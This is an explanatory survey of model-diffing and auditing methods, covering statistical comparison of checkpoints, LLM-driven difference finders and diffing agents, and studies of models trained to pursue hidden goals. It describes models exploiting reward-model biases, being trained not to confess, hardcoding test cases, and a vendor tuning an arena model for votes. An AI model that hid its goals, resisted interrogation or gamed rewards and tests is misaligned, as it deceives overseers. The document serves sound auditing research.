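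Most commercial interfaces don't offer full scores. Some return log-probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens, sometimes just five. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities in place of logits, because at any one position the two differ by the same amount for every token, so the same tokens show the largest increases. But the cutoff leaves out unlikely tokens. "Cake" at 1 in 53,000 would never make a list of five, and if the two models' lists hardly overlap, there is little to subtract. *Diff Mining* suggests that sampling the same prompt many times might recover some patterns, but sampling can't show a change before it reaches the text, which is the main advantage of scores.

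## What does comparing behavior alone show?

An outsider who can send prompts to two models can compare their answers without seeing their weights, activations or next-token scores, so this works even for closed models, as long as the developer still offers both versions. It is the most direct way to test a claim about behavior. But answers vary by chance and with prompt format, and a comparison can reveal only behavior that its prompts bring out.

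### Building a contrast set

Suppose an outsider suspects that post-training made a model flatter its users. One way to check is with a *contrast set*, a set of prompts given to the checkpoints from before and after post-training, often in pairs that differ in one respect. One prompt might ask for an opinion of "my business plan", and the other might present the same plan as a stranger's. If the share of answers that praise the plan rises from 30% to 60% when it is the user's, but only from 28% to 35% when it is a stranger's, then 23 points of the 30-point rise depend on whose plan it is. A general increase in cheerfulness would have raised both rates by similar amounts.

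Each prompt needs several answers from each model, because models usually pick their words partly at random. If two identical models each show a trait half the time and you take five answers from each, the counts will differ by three or more about 11% of the time. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this, because rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware, or when a server processes the request alongside different requests (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*).

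The outsider also needs fresh prompts to test each hypothesis, because a pattern noticed in a set of answers will fit those answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) divide the prompts into two groups before they start. They keep all answers to a prompt in the same group, since those answers tend to resemble one another. One language model reads answers from the first group and proposes a difference between the two models being compared. Another reads answers from the second group, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of each model.

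### When the base model can't chat

Prompts for a post-trained model normally use a *chat template*, a format with special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model may not process these markers correctly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produce gibberish, so the researchers gave the base model plain text and the post-trained model the usual template. On introspective questions, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's answers and under 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template.

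Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the two effects in eight pairs of models by also running the post-trained models on plain text. These are the average results for questions that invited the models to talk about themselves:

| Type of answer | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI" | 12% | 36% | 53% |
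| Claim of experience, such as "I feel" | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Post-training made disclaimers more common in both formats. It nearly tripled claims of experience on plain text but almost eliminated them with the template. An outsider who tested only one format would have missed that the direction of this effect depends on the format. Maczan also included factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, and hardly any answers to those mentioned the model itself.

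Giving both models plain text keeps the format constant, so any difference comes from the weights. *LLM DNA* (2025) found that leaving out the template made it slightly easier to predict from models' answers which models were related. But developers do most post-training in the chat format, and users interact with the model in that format, so a plain-text comparison can miss what training taught. Running all three conditions is best.

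The base model's prompt also has to show that an answer should come next. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three sample questions and answers before each real question, and in one experiment gives the post-trained model the same prompt. The samples have to be chosen carefully, because a base model given three blunt answers will probably answer the real question bluntly too.

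*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted people's choices in bargaining and other repeated games. Each prompt ended with the beginning of a data record, so that the next word had to be a decision such as "accept" or "reject". The researchers then compared the probability of each option, which requires access to next-token scores. With each model in its usual format, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The base models' advantage therefore doesn't depend on the format, although its apparent size might.

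### Counting the changes

Suppose the outsider gives 200 prompts to both models and records whether each answer shows the suspected behavior:

| | Post-trained: present | Post-trained: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: present | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Base: absent | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The behavior appears in 20 base answers and 44 post-trained answers. Because both models answered the same prompts, the two totals aren't independent, and a test that treats them as independent will misjudge the uncertainty. *McNemar's test* looks only at the prompts on which the models disagree. Here 30 prompts changed one way and 6 the other. If training had no overall effect on the behavior, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With $b$ changes one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

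$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-6)^2}{36}=16.$$

When there is no real difference, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reaches 16 about 6 times in 100,000. An exact calculation is safer when the models disagree on only a few prompts. It gives the probability that 36 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6, which is about 7 in 100,000.

Ignoring the pairing would have given a statistic of only 10.7. Kübler and colleagues use paired tests to check whether compression has damaged a model, and they could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. They recommend dropping prompts on which the two models are unlikely to differ, since those add computation without helping the test. The other 164 prompts still affect the size of the effect, which is 12 percentage points here, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18.

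McNemar's test takes one result per prompt. Five answers to each of 200 prompts are not 1,000 independent results, so someone with repeated samples should average the scores for each prompt and test the 200 differences between checkpoints.

### Testing many hypotheses

An outsider who doesn't know what changed may test many possible differences. If they test 100 at the 5% level and none is real, they should expect about five false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%.

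A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005. The 200-prompt example would still pass, but weaker real effects might not. Pope and colleagues use the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which ranks the hypotheses from smallest p-value to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing differed. With 100 hypotheses, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.0005, the second smallest with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. It then accepts the last hypothesis that passes and every hypothesis ranked before it. This aims to keep the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false at 5% or less. The number of hypotheses has to include those the outsider tried and abandoned.

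Skipping this step can produce many false findings. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in a model's behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the investigating models relied on their own judgment, an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. The researchers estimated this by trying to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. Reserving half of the original queries for formal tests reduced the false share to about 10%, the target, but also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Most of these tasks involved a single model, but someone comparing two models would face the same trade-off.

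The results of even a careful test depend on its prompts. Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. On prompts that asked for completions about people and other entities, about 10 of 50 passed, and those hypotheses described vaguer and less accurate answers. An outsider who used only the first set of prompts might have concluded that the training had no side effects.

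### Language models that look for differences

*VibeCheck* was an early system for finding differences that nobody had specified in advance. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read pairs of answers and propose scales on which they differed, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judged which answer in each new pair was higher on each scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The system kept the scales on which the judges agreed and the models differed, then looked for more scales in the pairs whose answers it still couldn't tell apart.

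In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the scales were 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer, but only 61% accurate at predicting which answer users preferred. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier and discussed ethics less. Dunlap and colleagues caution that users may prefer an answer for some other reason, such as its accuracy, and that repeated runs can produce different scales.

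Kempf and colleagues compared a revised version of this approach with one based on a sparse autoencoder. Both start with two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts from the public WildChat collection.

The first method has a language model list the differences within each pair of answers. It groups similar differences, summarizes each group as a hypothesis and attributes the behavior to whichever model showed it more often. The second method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers. A language model turns those latents into hypotheses. The autoencoder runs on the reader's activations, so the outsider doesn't need access to the internals of the models under comparison.

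Kempf and colleagues evaluate the hypotheses with five measures. A language-model judge first compares answers to 500 new prompts. If it attributes the behavior to the predicted model in $b$ pairs and to the other model in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in total, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{b+c}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

In the 200-prompt example, frequency would be 18% and accuracy 83% if the judge called the other 164 pairs ties. Earlier work combined these into one score, equivalent to $(b-c)/n$. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

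Two more measures are how interesting and how abstract a hypothesis is, each rated from 1 to 5 by three language models and averaged. The last is the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the answers that suggested them.

The researchers tried both methods on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both noticed the harmful advice. These are some of the differences that the first method found in the fine-tuned model:

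| Difference | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Invented or unsupported facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |

The difference in length was real. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose differences Google had not documented. Both methods detected that the newer preview used more tables. They confirmed this by counting the share of answers with tables, which had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The first method's description referred to using tables to organize information, while the second's referred to more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw a table in plain text. The first method generally produced more abstract descriptions, but the two had similar overall ratings for accuracy, frequency and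 interest.

Both methods can use only the answers to a fixed set of prompts. Kempf and colleagues don't think the methods have been tested enough to serve as safety audits on their own.

### Agents that write their own prompts

An investigator who reads the answers to one prompt before choosing the next can follow up a hunch. In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind describes "diffing agents" that do this. An agent starts from an ordinary request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It then has up to ten turns, in each of which it can send new prompts and collect up to five answers per prompt from each model. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical, explore widely, look for cases that contradict its hypothesis, and report a difference only if the evidence holds up. The researchers ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models.

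The agent compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that, when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, the newer model always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne. The older model varied both the name and the gender. A benchmark would be unlikely to test for this.

As a control, the researchers gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported would be false. They describe the false-positive rate as low and expect that it would fall further if a second agent independently checked the first one's hypotheses. This control measures how often the agent reports a difference by chance, but not whether it can find a real one.

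To test that, they planted behaviors with hidden instructions. They combined seven triggers, such as a prompt under 30 words or one that mentions an animal, with three behaviors: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British English. A language model checked each prompt and inserted the instruction only if the trigger was present, so the model was otherwise unchanged. Naming the exact trigger earned half a point, as did naming the exact behavior. A description that was correct but too narrow earned a quarter point.

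The agent often solved these puzzles fully or partly. In one case it reported that a model answered short English prompts in French and put the cutoff at about 175 to 180 characters, close to the actual cutoff of 30 words. It was generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. Triggers missing from the starting prompts should be harder to find, since the agent has to come up with them itself. In one example, spelling mistakes triggered British English, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake. The agent reported only a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" and scored zero.

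The planted behaviors were so conspicuous that an agent with access to only one model often noticed them, so the researchers compared the two kinds of agent on subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer or switching the indentation of Python code between two and four spaces. The agent with access to both models almost always did better. In one test, a model switched its indentation whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the indentation but missed the trigger. The agent with one model reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. That may well have been true, but the agent had no second model for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether this was unusual.

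### An assumption that every method missed

Both groups also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that a team including three of Kempf's co-authors had trained to assume that the user is female. Kempf and colleagues did not detect this assumption with either of their methods. They instead reported that the model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and made up facts.

Kempf and colleagues then looked into why. The model did assume a female user when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to prompt that assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It labeled advice to dress modestly, "especially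 for women", as assuming a female user in one answer and as neutral in another.

Google DeepMind's agent could have asked about weddings, but it missed the assumption too. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote single paragraphs with little formatting, often didn't mention being an AI in safety-critical conversations, and gave final answers to puzzles without showing its work. Several of these differences seemed real when the researchers spot-checked them. They argue that the problem was with the model organism, not the agent, because the fine-tuning had also damaged the model in more noticeable ways. They suspect that many model organisms have this problem, though they examined only this one.

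The side effects seem to be real, but they don't fully excuse the agent's failure to find the assumption about gender. Each run stops once the agent has confirmed one difference, so an obvious side effect can keep it from finding a subtler difference. Turning a base model into an assistant changes far more than this fine-tuning did, so an outsider would have the same difficulty with a released model. It might help to tell the agent to ignore differences it has already found, or to give it evidence from inside the models, which gave auditing agents a large advantage in the tests of average activation differences. An outsider who already suspected the assumption could write 200 questions about clothes and gifts and count the answers, but nothing in the agent's reports pointed to gender.

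### From behavior to reward

The most frequent change in behavior may have little to do with the purpose of the training. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, shorter answers were about 24 times as common as harmful advice. The short answers probably came from the style of the training examples, but an outsider who ranked the differences by frequency would conclude that the developer mainly wanted brevity.

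A model's behavior can also come from a reward that a developer applied to a different model. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The new version reasoned step by step, but it also rejected harm more consistently and favored human supervision. The researchers suggest that it picked up these values from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained partly on human feedback. If so, an outsider would be wrong to infer that the imitation stage rewarded the Llama model for safety.

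Behavior sometimes reveals the topic of a change. Pope and colleagues directly edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers.

Identifying a reward is harder. Google DeepMind's agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when a user mentioned self-harm. Google might have rewarded the older model for offering helplines in a crisis, and the behavior might have spread to other dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on refusals that included helplines could have had the same effect. An outsider could vary the prompts to find out exactly when the helplines appear, but both explanations might still fit the results.

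Behavior is more useful for ruling out rewards than for confirming one. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a developer rewarded only correct answers or also rewarded user approval. These rewards favor different answers when a user is confidently wrong, so the outsider can write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user first states a wrong answer. If the post-trained checkpoint agrees with the mistake more often than the earlier checkpoint does when both are prompted in the same format, a reward for correctness alone is a poor explanation.

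## Can these methods expose a goal that a model was trained to hide?

Comparing checkpoints is harder when the developer has trained the later model to conceal what it learned. Researchers have built dozens of such models to test what investigators can still find. Comparisons with the original model have revealed topics the training covered and some individual behaviors. A single goal behind many behaviors has been much harder to find, and the investigators who found one relied on training documents that discussed it.

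### One goal behind 52 behaviors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one group at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal and four teams tried to find it. The goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

The trainers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They generated articles, memos and research abstracts about these biases, some citing a fictional Oxford study, and continued pretraining the model on them. They then fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the biases, and applied RL with a simulated reward model that had the same 47.

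One of the 47 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that such biases might affect a model's behavior. Some of the RL prompts were attempts to extract a confession, so the training rewarded concealment.

Marks and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model had learned a general goal or only 47 separate habits. First, they measured how often it exploited the five biases it had only read about. The rate rose substantially during post-training, although no training stage had rewarded those behaviors. Second, they showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer, and did so more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models rather than to another group, such as mathematicians.

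The model's goal was therefore broader than its reward. The simulated reward model's scores did not depend on the five held-out behaviors, so even a perfect reconstruction of the reward would not have revealed them. Marks and colleagues also make this distinction, saying that a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, whether or not its developer trained it on that objective.

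### Four teams and one set of documents

To win, a team had to attribute the model's odd behavior to its knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. The hours in this table run until a team discovered that knowledge:

| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Researcher-hours | Found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
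| 2 | Weights, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, but used only prompts | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 70 | No |

The first two teams started as one, but a researcher in New York found the answer before most of its members in California were awake, so the organizers moved everyone who hadn't seen the answer to a separate team.

All three successful teams found the documents about reward models, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. The New York researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which of the autoencoder's latents were active. The training texts that most activated one of them were the documents about biases. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary semantic search of the collection with the same sentence, and one of these documents came up 20th. That search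 didn't use the model, so the researcher's quick success is weak evidence that the autoencoder had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. The autoencoder did find the relevant latent in some cases where text search failed, for example when the only input was a recipe with unexpected chocolate.

Team 2 listed strange behaviors and eventually found a similar latent by giving the model the list. Team 3 made the model begin its answers with a remark about what it should remember not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, the team searched for Carlos Mendoza, a name it had noticed, and found the documents. The model that generated those documents had reused the name, as another model did with Dr. Elena Rodriguez in the false-fact documents.

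Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviors. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained the model to show each one, whereas a team with the data could see that it contained no demonstrations of a few of them. Marks and colleagues believe that Team 4 could have succeeded, because Team 3's prompts didn't require the data and the model would list all 52 biases if asked directly about the Oxford study. But Team 4 also had different members, from outside Anthropic, so one game isn't enough to tell how much of its failure came from lacking the data.

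The game provides little evidence about comparing checkpoints, since the teams didn't receive an earlier one. Marks and colleagues briefly tried stage-wise model diffing afterwards and found it ineffective, though they didn't study it enough to be confident.

### A version that outsiders can compare

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., December 2025) released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The original Llama is also public, so anyone can compare the two.

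The researchers used the same documents but replaced the fine-tuning and RL with DPO. They scored several answers to each prompt by how many biases each one exploited, then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The resulting model also exploited biases held out of this stage. The researchers then used a final round of DPO to train it to resist an automated interrogator.

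Before that last round, the model would explain its movie recommendations by saying that reward models liked them. Afterwards, it said the movies were valuable suggestions. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, or complete a third-person description of its own behavior, had sometimes exposed the original Claude-based model, but neither technique worked on the Llama version.

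A denial from this model may not always be concealment. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B describes itself unreliably, both before and after this training, and may be unable to report its hidden goal. However, its confessions before the last round suggest that it could at least repeat what the documents said.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. One latent was active when the model quoted a country's population, added a needless decimal place, recommended a movie or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward-model biases. This suggests that the model had linked these behaviors to one another and to the documents. But in the original Llama, the latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so someone without the documents might have labeled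 it "chemistry". The researchers don't know whether finding the latent would have helped an auditing team.

### What "Kotlin" and "chocolate" establish

*Diff Mining* applied its method, which counts the tokens whose scores rise most often on general text, to the replication and the original Llama. A single pass, with no prompts about the biases, produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52. Here are some of them:

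| Token | Rank | Supposed bias of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 5 | Penalize nullable types in code written in Kotlin |
| chocolate | 8 | Prefer recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11 | Prefer a chemical element's atomic number in parentheses |
| decimal | 12 | Prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| Hindi | 32 | Penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers |

Variants of "AI" ranked first through fourth. Other reference texts revealed other biases. Spanish text raised the scores of color words, which reward models supposedly like in Spanish answers. Math problems pointed to a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

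This is impressive for a model that resists interrogation, but the tokens mostly indicate topics rather than behaviors. "Chocolate" and "decimal" come close to naming a behavior. "Kotlin" names only a programming language, and nobody could infer from it that the model had read about a penalty for nullable types. The researchers also already had a list of the biases and matched the tokens against it. Someone without the list might have concluded from matches such as Swift, Scala, JavaScript and Perl that the model had been trained for programming.

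The tokens are even weaker evidence that the model seeks high reward. In the original experiment, the Claude model that had been trained on all the documents but not yet post-trained exploited the biases about as often as ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it showed almost no tendency to exploit new ones. Diff Mining would probably produce a similar list for a model at that stage, because it also works on models whose only additional training was on documents about cakes. A list of tokens therefore can't show whether a model exploits the biases or has only been trained on documents about them. The token "AI" would also fit a model trained on technology news.

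The color words are more suggestive because they rise on Spanish text, where the bias would apply, and this bias was one of those held out of the preference training. But the documents alone could have taught the model to associate Spanish with colors.

An outsider could use the tokens to design stronger tests. To look for a behavior, they could ask both checkpoints for recipes and count how many contain unnecessary chocolate. To test for the goal, they could repeat the news-article experiment on both checkpoints with a newly invented reward-model bias. If only the post-trained model adopts the new preference, and it adopts mathematicians' preferences less, separately trained habits would be a poor explanation for the result. This test doesn't require training data, but the outsider must first think of reward models, and the token "AI" only faintly suggests them.

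### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Tests on one model can't establish which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors trained in one of four ways. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained a similar set based on Qwen3 14B.

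They implanted each behavior using either documents or demonstrations. For the document version, they trained the model on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 showed the behavior, and used a system prompt that identified the model as PRISM-4. For the demonstration version, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones.

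The researchers then trained each model not to confess. One method was supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model had rewritten to remove the confession. The other was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on separate sets of good and bad answers, with the rewritten answers as the good set and the original confessions as the bad set.

An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior, so a success means that the answer was on its shortlist, not that the agent had singled it out. These are some of the average success rates:

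| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain-text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools use a second language model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of these techniques improved on ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it.

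Tools that read activations helped mainly with the easiest models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and then fine-tuned against confession, but lowered it by nearly four points for models trained with KTO. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. In models that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they didn't engage in.

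### Why documents give more away

How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

A likely reason is that the documents describe the behavior. A model that learns to predict sentences about PRISM-4 flattering its users can produce similar sentences about itself. A model trained on flattering answers learns to flatter without ever having to describe the habit. The confession rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report fit this explanation. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and demonstration-trained models to about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

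The descriptions could still be elicited in other formats. Plain-text completion resembles the documents more than it resembles a chat. With generated prompts, it exposed 87% of the document-trained models that had been fine-tuned against confession and 83% of those trained with KTO. The overall average was 58%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models.

Ordinary post-training is closer to the demonstrations. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the auditing game may also have been unusually easy for teams with access to the training data, because the documents stated the facts behind the model's behavior.

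### Removing the training against confession

Most AuditBench tools examine only the finished model. Someone who also has the original can try to undo the concealment and then simply ask. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* does this by *rank truncation*. It splits each weight difference into directions by singular value decomposition, keeps only the strongest, and adds that back to the original weights:

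$$W_{\mathrm{trunc}}=W_{\mathrm{base}}+\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top.$$

The idea came from the *stable rank* of the differences, which measures how many directions do most of the work:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Two equal singular values give a stable rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.1. The researchers found that most matrices in an AuditBench model had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest direction held the behavior and the weaker ones held the effects of training the model not to confess.

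They asked each truncated model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. Before truncation, a model trained to praise Anthropic researchers gave a bland reply about hedging too much. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

Success was between 85% and 98% on document-trained models, but only 18% to 38% on demonstration-trained ones. Plain-text completion had already reached 83% to 87% on document-trained models without the original model, so the improvement there is modest. The investigators also differed, so GPT-5 may account for some of it. The low success rate on demonstration-trained models is what you would expect if truncation only removes the concealment, because these models seldom confessed even before they were taught not to.

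Nobody has confirmed that the strongest direction encodes the behavior. AuditBench may also be a favorable case because it trained the behavior and the concealment as two separate adapters and then added them together. The two might be harder to separate if a developer trained them at the same time.

The researchers also tried truncation on the replication with 52 biases, where the agent's ten guesses allowed it to name at most ten:

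| Directions kept | Biases identified | Did the agent mention reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

With three directions kept, the model's responses sometimes explained a habit by describing what reward models penalize. This comes closer to the hidden goal than Diff Mining's tokens do. But the experiment was brief, and an outsider wouldn't know in advance how many directions to keep. The model may also have been repeating its training documents, in which case the responses would be evidence more of what those documents contained than of the model's goal.

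A second method, *adversarial decoding*, is a form of logit-difference amplification, so it needs next-token scores instead of weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper by Naphade, Ramanathan, Ryd and Shenoy, reports that the method matched rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked when the researchers replaced the original model with a reference that had a safety prompt, which could help outsiders when a developer hasn't released a base checkpoint.

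### Later results on the same models

Shenoy and colleagues' trained interpreter scored 59% on AuditBench, barely above the 58% for plain-text completion, although the two figures come from separate tests. On the model with 52 biases, one of the 16 biases the interpreter identified had been held out of the preference training. The interpreter could therefore identify a behavior that no stage had directly rewarded, but its output never included the goal that would explain that behavior.

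In November 2026, Boëlle and colleagues tested their improved interpreter on the Qwen versions and counted how often its answers named the hidden behavior. Their reported gains imply a rate of about 23% for three of the four training configurations, but only about 9% for models trained on documents and then with KTO. They suspect that these models were too different from the ones the interpreter had learned from, which were mostly trained on demonstrations. AuditBench's agent had found document-trained models easier to audit, so how hard a model is to audit depends partly on the tool.

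In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues instead measure how easily a model learns a suspected behavior. They fine-tune the suspect model and the original on the same examples, but update only a random fraction of the adjustable weights. If the suspect model already has the behavior, it should need less training to show it openly. Neither model learns the behavior when too few weights are updated, and both learn it when all of them are, so the difference appears at intermediate fractions.

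They tested this on seven of the Qwen models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the combination that had been hardest for AuditBench's agent. Updating 10% to 20% of the adapter weights separated all seven from the original Qwen. They chose models that already showed their behavior clearly in suitable situations, so subtler cases may be harder.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. For a model trained to be skeptical of specific AI legislation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. This makes the method more practical for an auditor with only a rough suspicion, but a positive result would show only that the model had some related tendency. The auditor would still need to discover that legislation brings it out.

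## What have comparisons shown about widely used released models?

Comparisons of released models have found real differences in behavior and some plausible training topics, but have been much less successful at identifying what a developer rewarded. In the best-confirmed case, users noticed the difference between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick within days, and the explanation came from Meta. Several other findings are based on a few latents or flagged conversations.

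### Two models named Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That score came from a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It was better than GPT-4o's score and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

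Meta had disclosed this only in part. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta labeled the arena version experimental, but that many users assumed it was the public model. They realized it wasn't when the public version's answers lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen on the site. On April 8, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the arena version was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, called it "a chat-optimised version we experimented with".

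LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the arena version's head-to-head contests. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used them to measure the difference, although they could no longer query the arena version. They had the public model answer the same prompts and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their score for a trait is

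$$\text{strength}=(2p-1)\times\text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer over the other, and $p$ is the share of those picks that went to the arena version. The factor $2p-1$ is a form of *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. A strength of 0.97 for verbosity means that the arena version gave the wordier answer in at least 98% of the pairs where Gemini saw a difference.

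The same kappa can show which traits human voters favor. The table compares the arena version's five most distinctive traits with the preferences in two collections of human votes, one from LMArena in mid-2024 and one called MultiPref:

| Trait | Strength, arena version against public | Kappa, LMArena voters | Kappa, MultiPref annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
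| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

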